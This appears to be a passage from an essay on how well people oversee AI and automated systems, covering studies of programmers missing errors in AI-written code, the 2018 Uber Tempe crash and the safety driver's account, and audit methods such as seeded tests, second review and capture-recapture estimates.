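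It makes sense that people know more about their effort than about what they missed, since they experience the effort. Some of the 12 people interviewed before the experiment said they knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others said they might not notice when they were busy. An overseer may therefore be able to report truthfully that she hardly looked at something, without knowing whether it contained a fault.

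Yet participants rated their thoroughness after finishing the task, when those who had found a defect knew it and had good reason to feel thorough. The gap between 4.14 and 3.49 may therefore partly reflect success they already knew about. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, but some of the extra five minutes must have gone on fixing the defects.

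Once an overseer has fixed the defects they found, an auditor needs to know which of the remaining tasks contain a defect. It would therefore be more useful to compare the overseer's ratings for silent defects they missed with their ratings for correct code they accepted. If people felt equally thorough about both, the ratings could still show where they had checked least, but would not identify the faulty code.

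The other signs of good oversight have the same weakness. Participants spent 62% of the task not typing when they fixed a silent defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, and 43% when they did not. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong.

The experiment also differed from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the miss rate. The functions were short, and the researchers had chosen the defects. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which is probably far more than a programmer would expect from a good agent, and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that higher stakes would have led to more checking. The figures show that confident misses can be common among programmers, but they aren't an estimate of the miss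 rate at a software company.

### Judging one assertion at a time

A rating for a whole program covers many requirements, so a programmer may be sure of most of them but unsure of the one that matters. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had programmers judge individual assertions instead. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's output and raises an error if it isn't. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judged ten examples. Each example paired a working function with an AI-written assertion about it, and the programmers said whether the assertion was correct and how confident they were.

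The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. One function listed the items that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion about it looked plausible, but raised a false error if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion identified it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

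Because the programmers judged both kinds of assertion, the formulas from signal detection theory can be applied to the overall results. If an incorrect assertion is the signal, the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate is 26%:

d′ = z(0.49) − z(0.26) ≈ 0.62

c = −½ [z(0.49) + z(0.26)] ≈ 0.33

The programmers had low sensitivity and leaned towards accepting what they saw. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 62% of the incorrect assertions and accepted about 62% of the correct ones. They actually caught 49% and accepted 74%, so they look worse at finding faults, and better at recognising sound work, than their ability to tell the two apart would suggest. Kaufman and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, both of which the simple formulas count as bias: people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions, and it may take more mental effort to establish that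 an assertion is wrong than that it is right.

Programmers' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale of 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Confidence was therefore uninformative even when the question was about a single line of code. Time taken was a better sign, since programmers spent an average of 97 seconds on incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they rejected. But they spent only 103 seconds on correct assertions they accepted, so an auditor who rechecked the quickest acceptances would have to reread a lot of correct work.

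Some of the assertions came with a comment in ordinary language. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve judgments. Programmers who read comments that left out part of what the assertion required were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). That difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and exact comments was.

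Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers judged assertions more accurately, but *Looks Fine to Me* found that better Python programmers fixed more silent defects. The two tasks demand different skills, and the second result depends on very small groups at the extremes of Python ability. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, older models whose mistakes may differ from those programmers see today.

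### A clearer display and more confident misses

If people miss errors because an agent's work is tedious to review, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft and the University of Washington with a web-browsing agent. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

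In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly.

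For the third study, the researchers built an interface organized around the list of requirements, with links to the relevant screenshots and text. Each participant judged four answers with the earlier display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Earlier display | New interface |
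|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in correct answers accepted (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody using it rejected a correct answer. Participants' confidence in their judgment when they missed an error also rose by more than a point.

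The change matters to an auditor who uses reviewers' confidence to decide what to recheck. With the earlier display, participants were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones, so rechecking the answers they doubted would have been worthwhile. With the new interface, they were very slightly more confident in the wrong ones. A company that adopted a similar interface could see its staff work faster and feel more confident, but lose low confidence as a warning sign of errors.

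Each condition had only 11 missed errors, and several came from the same people. The confidence interval for the rise in participants' confidence on missed errors runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The finding needs repeating, but it has a plausible explanation. The new interface showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, so participants saw a tick even when the agent's record was wrong.

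### Confidence about what a draft contains

One study found that people's confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people to write an announcement or a roommate advertisement with an AI chatbot. Afterwards, each person answered multiple-choice questions about details in their own final draft, such as a time or a place, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

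They answered 881 of 1,187 questions correctly, or 74%. Only 10% of the answers with a confidence of 1 were correct, compared with 92% of those with a confidence of 5. The 10% is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, possibly because people who had not taken in a detail found the wrong options more plausible than the right one. Of the 58 people who got some questions right and some wrong, 50 were more confident on average when they were right.

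Even so, 102 of the answers rated 4 or 5 were wrong, which was 12.3% of these high-confidence answers and a third of all errors. At least one such wrong answer came from 36 of the 62 people. An auditor who rechecked only the details rated 3 or lower, about 30% of the total, would have found 204 of the 306 errors (67%). With the same rule, an auditor would have found 21% of the failures in *Looks Fine to Me*.

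Mei and colleagues also looked for signs of the confident errors in mouse and keyboard records. When writers were confident, they had gone back to the detail in their draft in 43% of the cases they got wrong and 57% of the cases they got right. This was one of five differences that were significant at the usual 5% level among the 40 measures tested. Chance alone would produce about two, so the individual differences need confirming, but all five suggested that writers had engaged less with the details they got wrong.

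### Why confidence helped in one task and not another

The table gives average confidence when people were right and when they were wrong. For the web-browsing agent, it covers only the answers that participants accepted.

| Study | What people rated | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Looks Fine to Me* | A whole program (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.05 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Their verdict on one assertion (0 to 5) | 3.98 to 4.14 | 3.98 to 4.14 |
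| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, earlier display | An agent's answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 3.64 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new interface | An agent's answer (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Mei and colleagues | Their memory of one detail (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 2.75 |

The differences most likely arise because people had different evidence when they gave their ratings. A writer who never read the meeting time in her draft finds that she can't remember it when asked, so she lowers her confidence. A programmer who never thought about refunds gets no question that would reveal the gap. She sees that the code passed its checks, as correct code would, so she has no particular reason to doubt it.

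In 29 of the 43 failures in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants relied on the required checks alone or added only generic ones. This fits Mazor's account of how people judge absence, because a passing check makes a programmer more confident that she would have noticed a defect, whether or not the code has one.

The browsing study suggests that people can sometimes tell when they have not verified an answer. The earlier display was long and tiring to read, and participants may have rated their confidence lower when they could not find what they needed in it. The new interface may have removed this useful doubt by giving them a neat list with most boxes ticked. Nobody tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why participants became more confident without catching more errors.

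More specific questions might help programmers too. A participant in the refund task who could easily have said yes to "Are you sure the code is correct?" might have realised that she didn't know the answer to "What total does it give after a full refund?" But whoever writes the question must already suspect that refunds are a problem. Narrowing the question also does not always work, as the flat confidence ratings for single assertions show.

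The writing study tested whether participants knew what the draft said, not whether they noticed the AI's errors. An answer counted as correct if it matched the draft, even if the draft was false. If a chatbot puts a lecture in the wrong hall, an organiser who reads the announcement carefully will remember the hall, answer the question correctly and be justifiably confident, but the audience will still go to the wrong place. The 12.3% figure is therefore the share of confident memories that were mistaken, and an auditor can't use it as the rate at which confident people miss an AI's mistakes.

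### Developers' estimates of their own speed

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task done by 16 experienced open-source developers. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers overestimated AI's benefit to their working time by an average of 40 percentage points, which implies they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

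The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it would have helped most.

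Agents have also made working time harder to measure. Both experiments depended on developers recording how long each task took. Some developers now start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes, and they told METR they found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken.

In a later survey, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them in early 2026. The median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had no independent record of what most of them had produced. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

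METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier 40-point error, they may have overcorrected for it, or their work may differ from other people's. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that warning people about past misjudgments makes their estimates more accurate.

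These findings are a reason to check developers' accounts of their work, but they don't show how well developers can estimate what they missed. A developer was present for all the hours she worked, and her mistake was in comparing them with the hours she would have needed without AI. Estimating her misses doesn't require that comparison, but it does require her to count things she never noticed, so she could be good at one kind of estimate and bad at the other.

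Working faster can increase the number of misses. Suppose a developer used to review five pieces of code an hour and miss one defect, and now reviews ten and misses four. She would be right to say that she had doubled her speed, but she would also have doubled her misses per piece of code, from one in five to two in five. A manager could confirm her speed from the logs without learning about the defects she missed.

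## The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash

Unlike the programmers who missed planted defects, Rafaela Vasquez had a great deal to lose by admitting what she had missed. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was alone in an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez gave her account to the police and to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators could compare her account with video of her in the driver's seat, data from the car and records from a streaming service.

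### The operator's task

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental automated driving system. While the system was driving, the company required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She also had to note unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

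The system left most emergencies to the safety driver. If it detected a danger that required hard braking, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and did not alert her during that time. If it could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

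Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs, typically because it rarely fails. The observers in the simulated luggage search likewise missed more targets when few bags contained one.

### Her account and the records

According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, Vasquez told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface and had not used her personal or work phone until she called 911 after the crash. The final report adds that she said her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Billeaud and Snow's Associated Press article *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

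| What Vasquez said | What the records show |
|---|---|
| She put her personal phone in her purse before driving. | About 15 minutes before the drive, she took a phone from a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. |
| Neither phone was in use until after the crash. | Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. |
| Moments before the crash, she was interacting with the tablet. | She had not touched the tablet for about 19 minutes, and it displayed nothing that needed a response. |
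| She did not see Herzberg before the collision. | She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before and began steering 0.02 seconds before. |

The NTSB also measured how often and for how long she looked down. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and she spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

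The streaming record is the clearest evidence against her account because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of where she was looking. Her statement about the tablet is harder to assess. The tablet data show that she didn't touch the screen, but she could have monitored it without touching it. The console slot where the NTSB thinks a phone could have stood is just below the tablet, so the conclusion that she was looking at a phone depends on telling apart two similar directions of gaze. The phone was out of the camera's view once she had put it down.

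Vasquez's statement that she didn't see Herzberg fits the records well. She looked down just before the system first detected Herzberg, who had only recently stepped off the median, so most of the crossing happened during that one glance. A driver who looked up a second before impact could easily feel that the pedestrian had come out of nowhere. Vasquez may therefore have truthfully described what she saw but wrongly explained why she saw so little.

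### The defence and the guilty plea

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the charge carried a prison sentence of at least one year.

Her lawyers later gave a different account of the phones. They said the show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work phone on her right knee, which displayed a messaging program that Uber employees used. By this account both phones were in use, contrary to what she had told investigators.

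The defence's version fits the streaming records, but that is weak evidence for it. Butler Eagle's *Police: Backup driver distracted* reported in 2018 that Tempe police had released a 300-page report describing the streaming, so any later explanation had to account for it. Agreement with a record is better evidence of a good memory if the person gives the account before learning what the record contains.

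If her lawyers were right, she was looking down for work and only listening to the show. That could affect how much people blame her, but her eyes would have been off the road for just as long. Using a phone this way for work might also have broken company rules. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* on the crash quotes a ban on using a hand-held device while driving a test vehicle. Drivers could use a mounted, hands-free device for official duties, but a phone resting on a knee wouldn't qualify.

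In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanor if she completed probation. There was no trial, so no jury decided which phone she had been looking at. The plea doesn't settle that question either, because she may have entered it to avoid the risk of prison on the original charge.

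It was also debatable how easily she could have seen Herzberg. In its preliminary report, the NTSB described the crossing as not directly lit by the streetlights, but in its final report it concluded that they lit Herzberg's path well enough for an operator to detect her. In a test four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 miles an hour could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. But the officer was looking for a pedestrian, and so had the same advantage as the 20 people in Näsholm and colleagues' pilot test who all saw the woman in the alley. The test shows that nothing hid Herzberg from view, but an unprepared driver would have noticed her later than the officer noticed the colleague.

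The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that her loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, and that the term "automation complacency" wrongly blames the operator's mental state. His objection is about blame, and would hold even if all the measurements of her gaze were correct.

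### Why her account may have been wrong

Vasquez may not have known how much time she spent looking down. Sixteen of the 23 glances in the last three minutes lasted less than 3 seconds, and she could have remembered them as quick checks without realising how much time they added up to. The NTSB reports include no estimate from her of the total to compare with the 34%. Losing track of time also wouldn't explain why she said that neither phone was in use, because she only had to know whether a show was playing to answer that correctly.

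Learning the outcome may also have altered her memory. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe they had expected it more than they really had, which is called hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, *"I Knew It Would Happen"*. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates and compared the answers with the originals. The students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

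Hindsight bias of this kind is a poor explanation for Vasquez's "came out of nowhere", because it would have led her to remember more warning of the collision than she had, and she remembered almost none. A more general kind of memory reconstruction could explain her statement about the tablet. Checking the tablet was part of her job, so when investigators asked why she had been looking down, she may have inferred that she was checking it and come to remember doing so.

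Hindsight can also bias the people who judge an overseer. Because they know that Herzberg was in the road, they may overestimate how obvious she would have been to a driver who did not know this.

Vasquez also had strong reasons to deny using a phone. Under company policy, she could be fired for any physical use of a phone while operating a test car, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch a video display. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, but neither rule protected her from dismissal or prosecution. Fear of blame also discourages hospital staff from reporting errors, but Vasquez couldn't avoid the subject by staying silent, because a woman had died and investigators were questioning her directly.

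A driver who faces liability may give a false account without deliberately lying. If she isn't sure what she was looking at, she may settle on the most innocent possibility and state it with more confidence than she has. Vasquez also had reason to know that a false account could be exposed, because operators had to check the car's dash cameras before each trip. That makes it somewhat less likely that she planned to deceive anyone, although she may have been in shock or assumed that nobody would study the footage.

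Poor awareness, altered memory and self-interest could each have led the driver to say that she was looking at the tablet, and more than one may have contributed. Their effects can't be separated, because by the time she spoke to investigators she knew the outcome and was in legal danger. Her denial that either phone was in use looks the most like concealment, because losing track of time can't explain it. But the streaming record shows only that the denial was wrong, not whether she knew that when she made it.

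Accounts from operators before the crash, given after uneventful shifts and with no penalty at stake, would have helped. If those operators also greatly underestimated how long they had looked away, hindsight and fear would not be needed to explain that kind of error. But this result would describe operators in general and could not establish what Vasquez was thinking.

### Recordings the company already had

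Uber could have compared operators' accounts with video long before the crash, because its test cars had cameras facing the driver's seat. Managers told the NTSB that they spot-checked the footage infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

The checks Uber did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, which gave the company reason to look further. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But it recorded only the checks that found a violation, so it couldn't calculate what share of checks found one. Even with complete records, that share would have been a poor guide to phone use across the workforce, because most checks followed a complaint.

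Otherwise, the company relied on what operators said about themselves and each other. It encouraged them to report their own and their colleagues' violations, although they could be fired for using a phone. In the autumn of 2017 it also stopped sending two people in each car, because the tablet had made it easier for one person to take notes. The NTSB criticises this change for removing a second person to watch the road and remind the operator of their duties. The change also removed the colleague most likely to see an operator using a phone.

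Vasquez had no disciplinary record and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The company based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so an operator could earn it without anyone measuring how much she watched the road. A review of her earlier trips might have shown whether she habitually looked down or whether the night of the crash was unusual, but the NTSB's glance measurements cover only the final trip.

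The Board concluded that Uber could review its operators' behaviour but rarely did, and that having only one operator in each car made this weak supervision more harmful. It also found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car again carried two people. If the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

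## Auditing human oversight of AI without relying on memory

Uber had video of its safety drivers but mostly watched it after a complaint, so its managers could not have known how often the drivers looked away from the road. An auditor of AI oversight wants to know how many errors the overseers miss, what kinds they miss, and why.

The auditor first has to decide what counts as an error. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this and fill it in for an AI system that assesses job applicants from interviews. In their example, overseers must judge whether individual assessments are adequate, whether the system works properly across all applicants, and whether it discriminates, for instance against people whose first language isn't English. The template also lists the risk that overseers will miss failures because there are many applicants and little time.

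Some of these failures appear only when somebody compares groups. If the system took three points off every non-native speaker's score, each score might look reasonable, and an overseer who checked them one at a time could find nothing wrong. An auditor who counted only faulty individual outputs wouldn't record that the overseer had missed anything.

To know why overseers miss errors, auditors need to count their false alarms. Without that count, auditors cannot use Langer, Baum and Schlicker's signal-detection account of oversight to tell low sensitivity from reluctance to report. The table shows two invented teams that catch the same share of errors.

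| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 70% | 70% |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | 2% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.58 | 1.37 |
| Bias, c | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Errors caught with the same sensitivity and no bias | 90% | 75% |

Team A recognises errors well but wants a lot of evidence before speaking up, so its manager might help most by making it easier to raise doubts. That would help Team B very little, since its members probably need better information, more training or more time. An auditor who knew only that both teams missed 30% of errors would have no reason to advise them differently.

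### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the auditor plants known errors in the work and counts how many the overseers catch. Airports do this routinely. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how a security officer looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides within seconds whether it is harmless. A suspicious bag goes to a second search, which shows whether the officer was right. A bag that the officer passes normally goes straight back to its owner, so the checkpoint records hits and false alarms but not misses.

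Threat image projection measures how often airport security officers miss test images of threats. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer reports it, and gives the officer feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports, following an EU rule, take officers off screening if they catch too small a share of these images. The officers must retrain and pass a test before they return.

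If an auditor plants 50 errors among an AI system's outputs and the overseers catch 35, the miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. With 200 planted errors and the same miss rate, the interval would shrink to about 24% to 37%. The interval for any one kind of error is wider than for the whole set. If ten of the 50 errors were wrong dates and the overseers missed three of them, the interval for wrong dates would be about 11% to 60%.

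These intervals account only for chance, and they are valid only if each planted error is an independent test. If the 50 errors were variations on five mistakes, or if three overseers made most of the misses, the true uncertainty would be larger.

The auditor can use the result to estimate how many real errors the overseers missed. If they catch 70% of errors and flagged 70 real ones in the same period, there were 100 real errors and they missed 30. Allowing for the interval around the 70% figure, they missed between 16 and 55. This calculation depends on overseers catching real errors about as often as planted ones, and critics of seeded tests doubt that they do.

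To investigate this doubt, Riz à Porta and colleagues took 600 projected images from a European airport's X-ray machines and had 51 officers rate how realistic they looked. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, the researchers found that 24% of the images showed a threat in an impossible position, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or at an odd angle to everything around it. In 26%, the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the images, but in only 8% of those with a threat projected onto a suitcase or other bag, so most of the faults occurred in images of loose items in trays.

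Such images probably make officers look better than they are, because a gun in plain view is easy to find and officers may learn to look for the odd angle. But officers at that airport caught 88% of projected threats. Even if they caught every unrealistic one, they still caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so their miss rate for realistic images was at most about 18%, instead of 12%. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose but that airports should reduce the faults.

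The same calculation can't be done for threats that are missing from the software's library. This problem is worse for an auditor of AI oversight, because the easiest errors to plant are ones that overseers have already shown they can catch. Better sources are complaints, accidents and errors that a second reviewer found after the overseers had passed them. *Looks Fine to Me* found that some defects are far easier to catch than others, so two honest auditors could report very different miss rates for the same team, depending on which errors they planted. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error avoids an average that reflects the auditor's selection more than the team's skill.

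Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share when there are more to find, as in the simulated luggage search. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards answering "no" when threats are rare. Airports project fake threats into X-ray images partly to counteract that shift. A seeded test may therefore improve the performance it is supposed to measure, and a company that ran one for a month and then stopped could expect its overseers to miss a larger share of errors afterwards than the test had shown.

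This is a good reason not to rely on a single intensive test. The concern is weaker if the auditor plants errors continuously, because overseers then meet real and planted errors in the same stream of work and cannot know which is which. The auditor can also plant fewer errors at a time. If an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, 20 of them faulty, then planting 50 errors in one month raises the share of faulty outputs from 0.2% to 0.7%. Spreading the 50 over a year raises it only to 0.24%, but the auditor has to wait a year for the results.

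Unlike a projected image of a bomb, an error planted in an AI agent's work might cause a payment to the wrong supplier or end up in a live program. Someone has to remove every planted error that the overseers approve before it takes effect. Seeded tests are therefore limited to work that the auditor can intercept, and are hard to use where an agent acts within seconds.

### A second look at what the overseers passed

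An auditor can have somebody else check a random sample of the outputs that overseers passed, rather than inventing errors to test the overseers with. Any errors this person finds are real, and appear in the proportions in which they occur.

Suppose the second reviewer checks 300 passed outputs and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all passed outputs were faulty, the probability of drawing 300 sound ones would be:

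(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If just under 1% of the passed outputs were faulty, a random sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed outputs are faulty. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 outputs without an error.

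A clean sample is better evidence about the outputs than about the overseers. If the sample leaves open an error rate of up to 1% among 10,000 passed outputs, the overseers could have missed as many as 100 errors. If they caught 70 others, their miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 59% (100 of 170). When errors are rare, a seeded test measures the miss rate with far less work.

The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer never misses anything. If she catches only 60% of the errors in the sample, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%. In practice it probably rises further, because the first reviewer has already missed these errors, so they are likely to be harder to spot. The table shows what happens to 100 hypothetical errors if each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones.

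| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Caught by the first reviewer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Passed by the first reviewer | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Caught by the second among those passed | 4.5 | 10.5 | 15 |

Each reviewer catches 60 of every 100 errors, but the second catches only 15 of the 40 that the first missed, or 38%. At that rate, if the second reviewer found no errors in 300 outputs that the first had passed, this would rule out only an error share above about 2.7% in those outputs.

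An auditor can measure how often a second reviewer misses errors by planting known errors in her sample, preferably ones that earlier overseers missed. It also helps not to tell her that a colleague has already passed everything in the sample. Where possible, she should check outputs against something other than her own reading. For example, she can test refund code by running it on a full refund, or compare an AI system's summary of an invoice with the bank's record of the payment.

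Second reviewers also raise false alarms. If this reviewer wrongly flagged 2% of correct outputs, she would report about six errors in a sample of 300 outputs that contained none. Someone has to check each reported error before the auditor counts it as a miss.

### Errors that two reviewers both missed

When two people check the same outputs without consulting each other, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what neither of them found. Suppose the first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 of the first reviewer's 30. The second reviewer has found 60% of a set of known errors. If she also found 60% of all the errors, her 24 imply a total of 40:

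estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors, so by this estimate there were four more that neither found. The estimate also puts the first reviewer's miss rate at 25% and the second's at 40%. Nobody had to plant errors or know the right answers in advance.

Biologists first used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate wildlife populations by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted it, hoping to decide when a document or program needed another inspection. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 37 to 50.

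More seriously, the formula assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) calls this a simplifying assumption and proposes a model without it. The assumption fails for the 100 easy and hard errors. Each reviewer would find 60, and about 45 of these would be the same, because both find nearly all the easy ones. The formula would give a total of 80. Since the reviewers found 75 between them, the auditor would conclude that five errors remained undetected, when 25 did.

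The reviewers in this example don't influence each other. They miss some of the same errors only because those errors are harder for everyone to find. Reviewers who had the same training, follow the same checklist or read the same reassuring explanation from the AI system would share even more blind spots. Errors that neither reviewer could recognise would be missing from both lists, and no formula could recover them.

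Research on software inspections confirms that the estimates tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. They added a correction based on experience, which improved the estimates in an experiment. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* reports a less encouraging attempt to calibrate estimates using the same models' errors on other inspections. The attempt ran into theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

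More reviewers help. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimate may be substantial. It recommends a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, together with a method called the jackknife. In its simplest form the jackknife uses the number of errors that exactly one reviewer found:

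estimated total = errors found + errors found by only one reviewer × (k − 1) / k

Here k is the number of reviewers. Two reviewers would find 75 of the 100 invented errors, including 30 found by only one of them, and the estimate would be 90 instead of 80. Four reviewers with the same abilities would find about 88, and the estimate would be about 104. The improvement is so neat because the example has just two levels of difficulty, while real errors vary more in difficulty.

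Estimates can also be much too high. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns of extreme results in both directions. If one reviewer concentrated on security and the other on arithmetic, they might find 30 and 24 errors with only six in common, and the formula would give a total of 120. An auditor with just two reviewers can reasonably take a small overlap as a sign that many errors remain or that the reviewers were looking for different things. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few errors remain.

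### What a log can establish

Logs of an AI system's work can show what it did, when an output reached the overseer, whether she opened it, how long it stayed on her screen and what she decided. Like the streaming record in the Tempe case, they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. If an overseer approved a 30-page analysis four seconds after opening it, the log shows that she didn't read it.

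A log can show that an overseer could not have understood an output, but not that she did understand it. If an output stayed open for ten minutes, she may have been reading it, thinking about something else or away from her desk. Even recording her gaze wouldn't settle whether she understood it, since drivers in the simulator failed to report some motorcycles that they had looked at directly.

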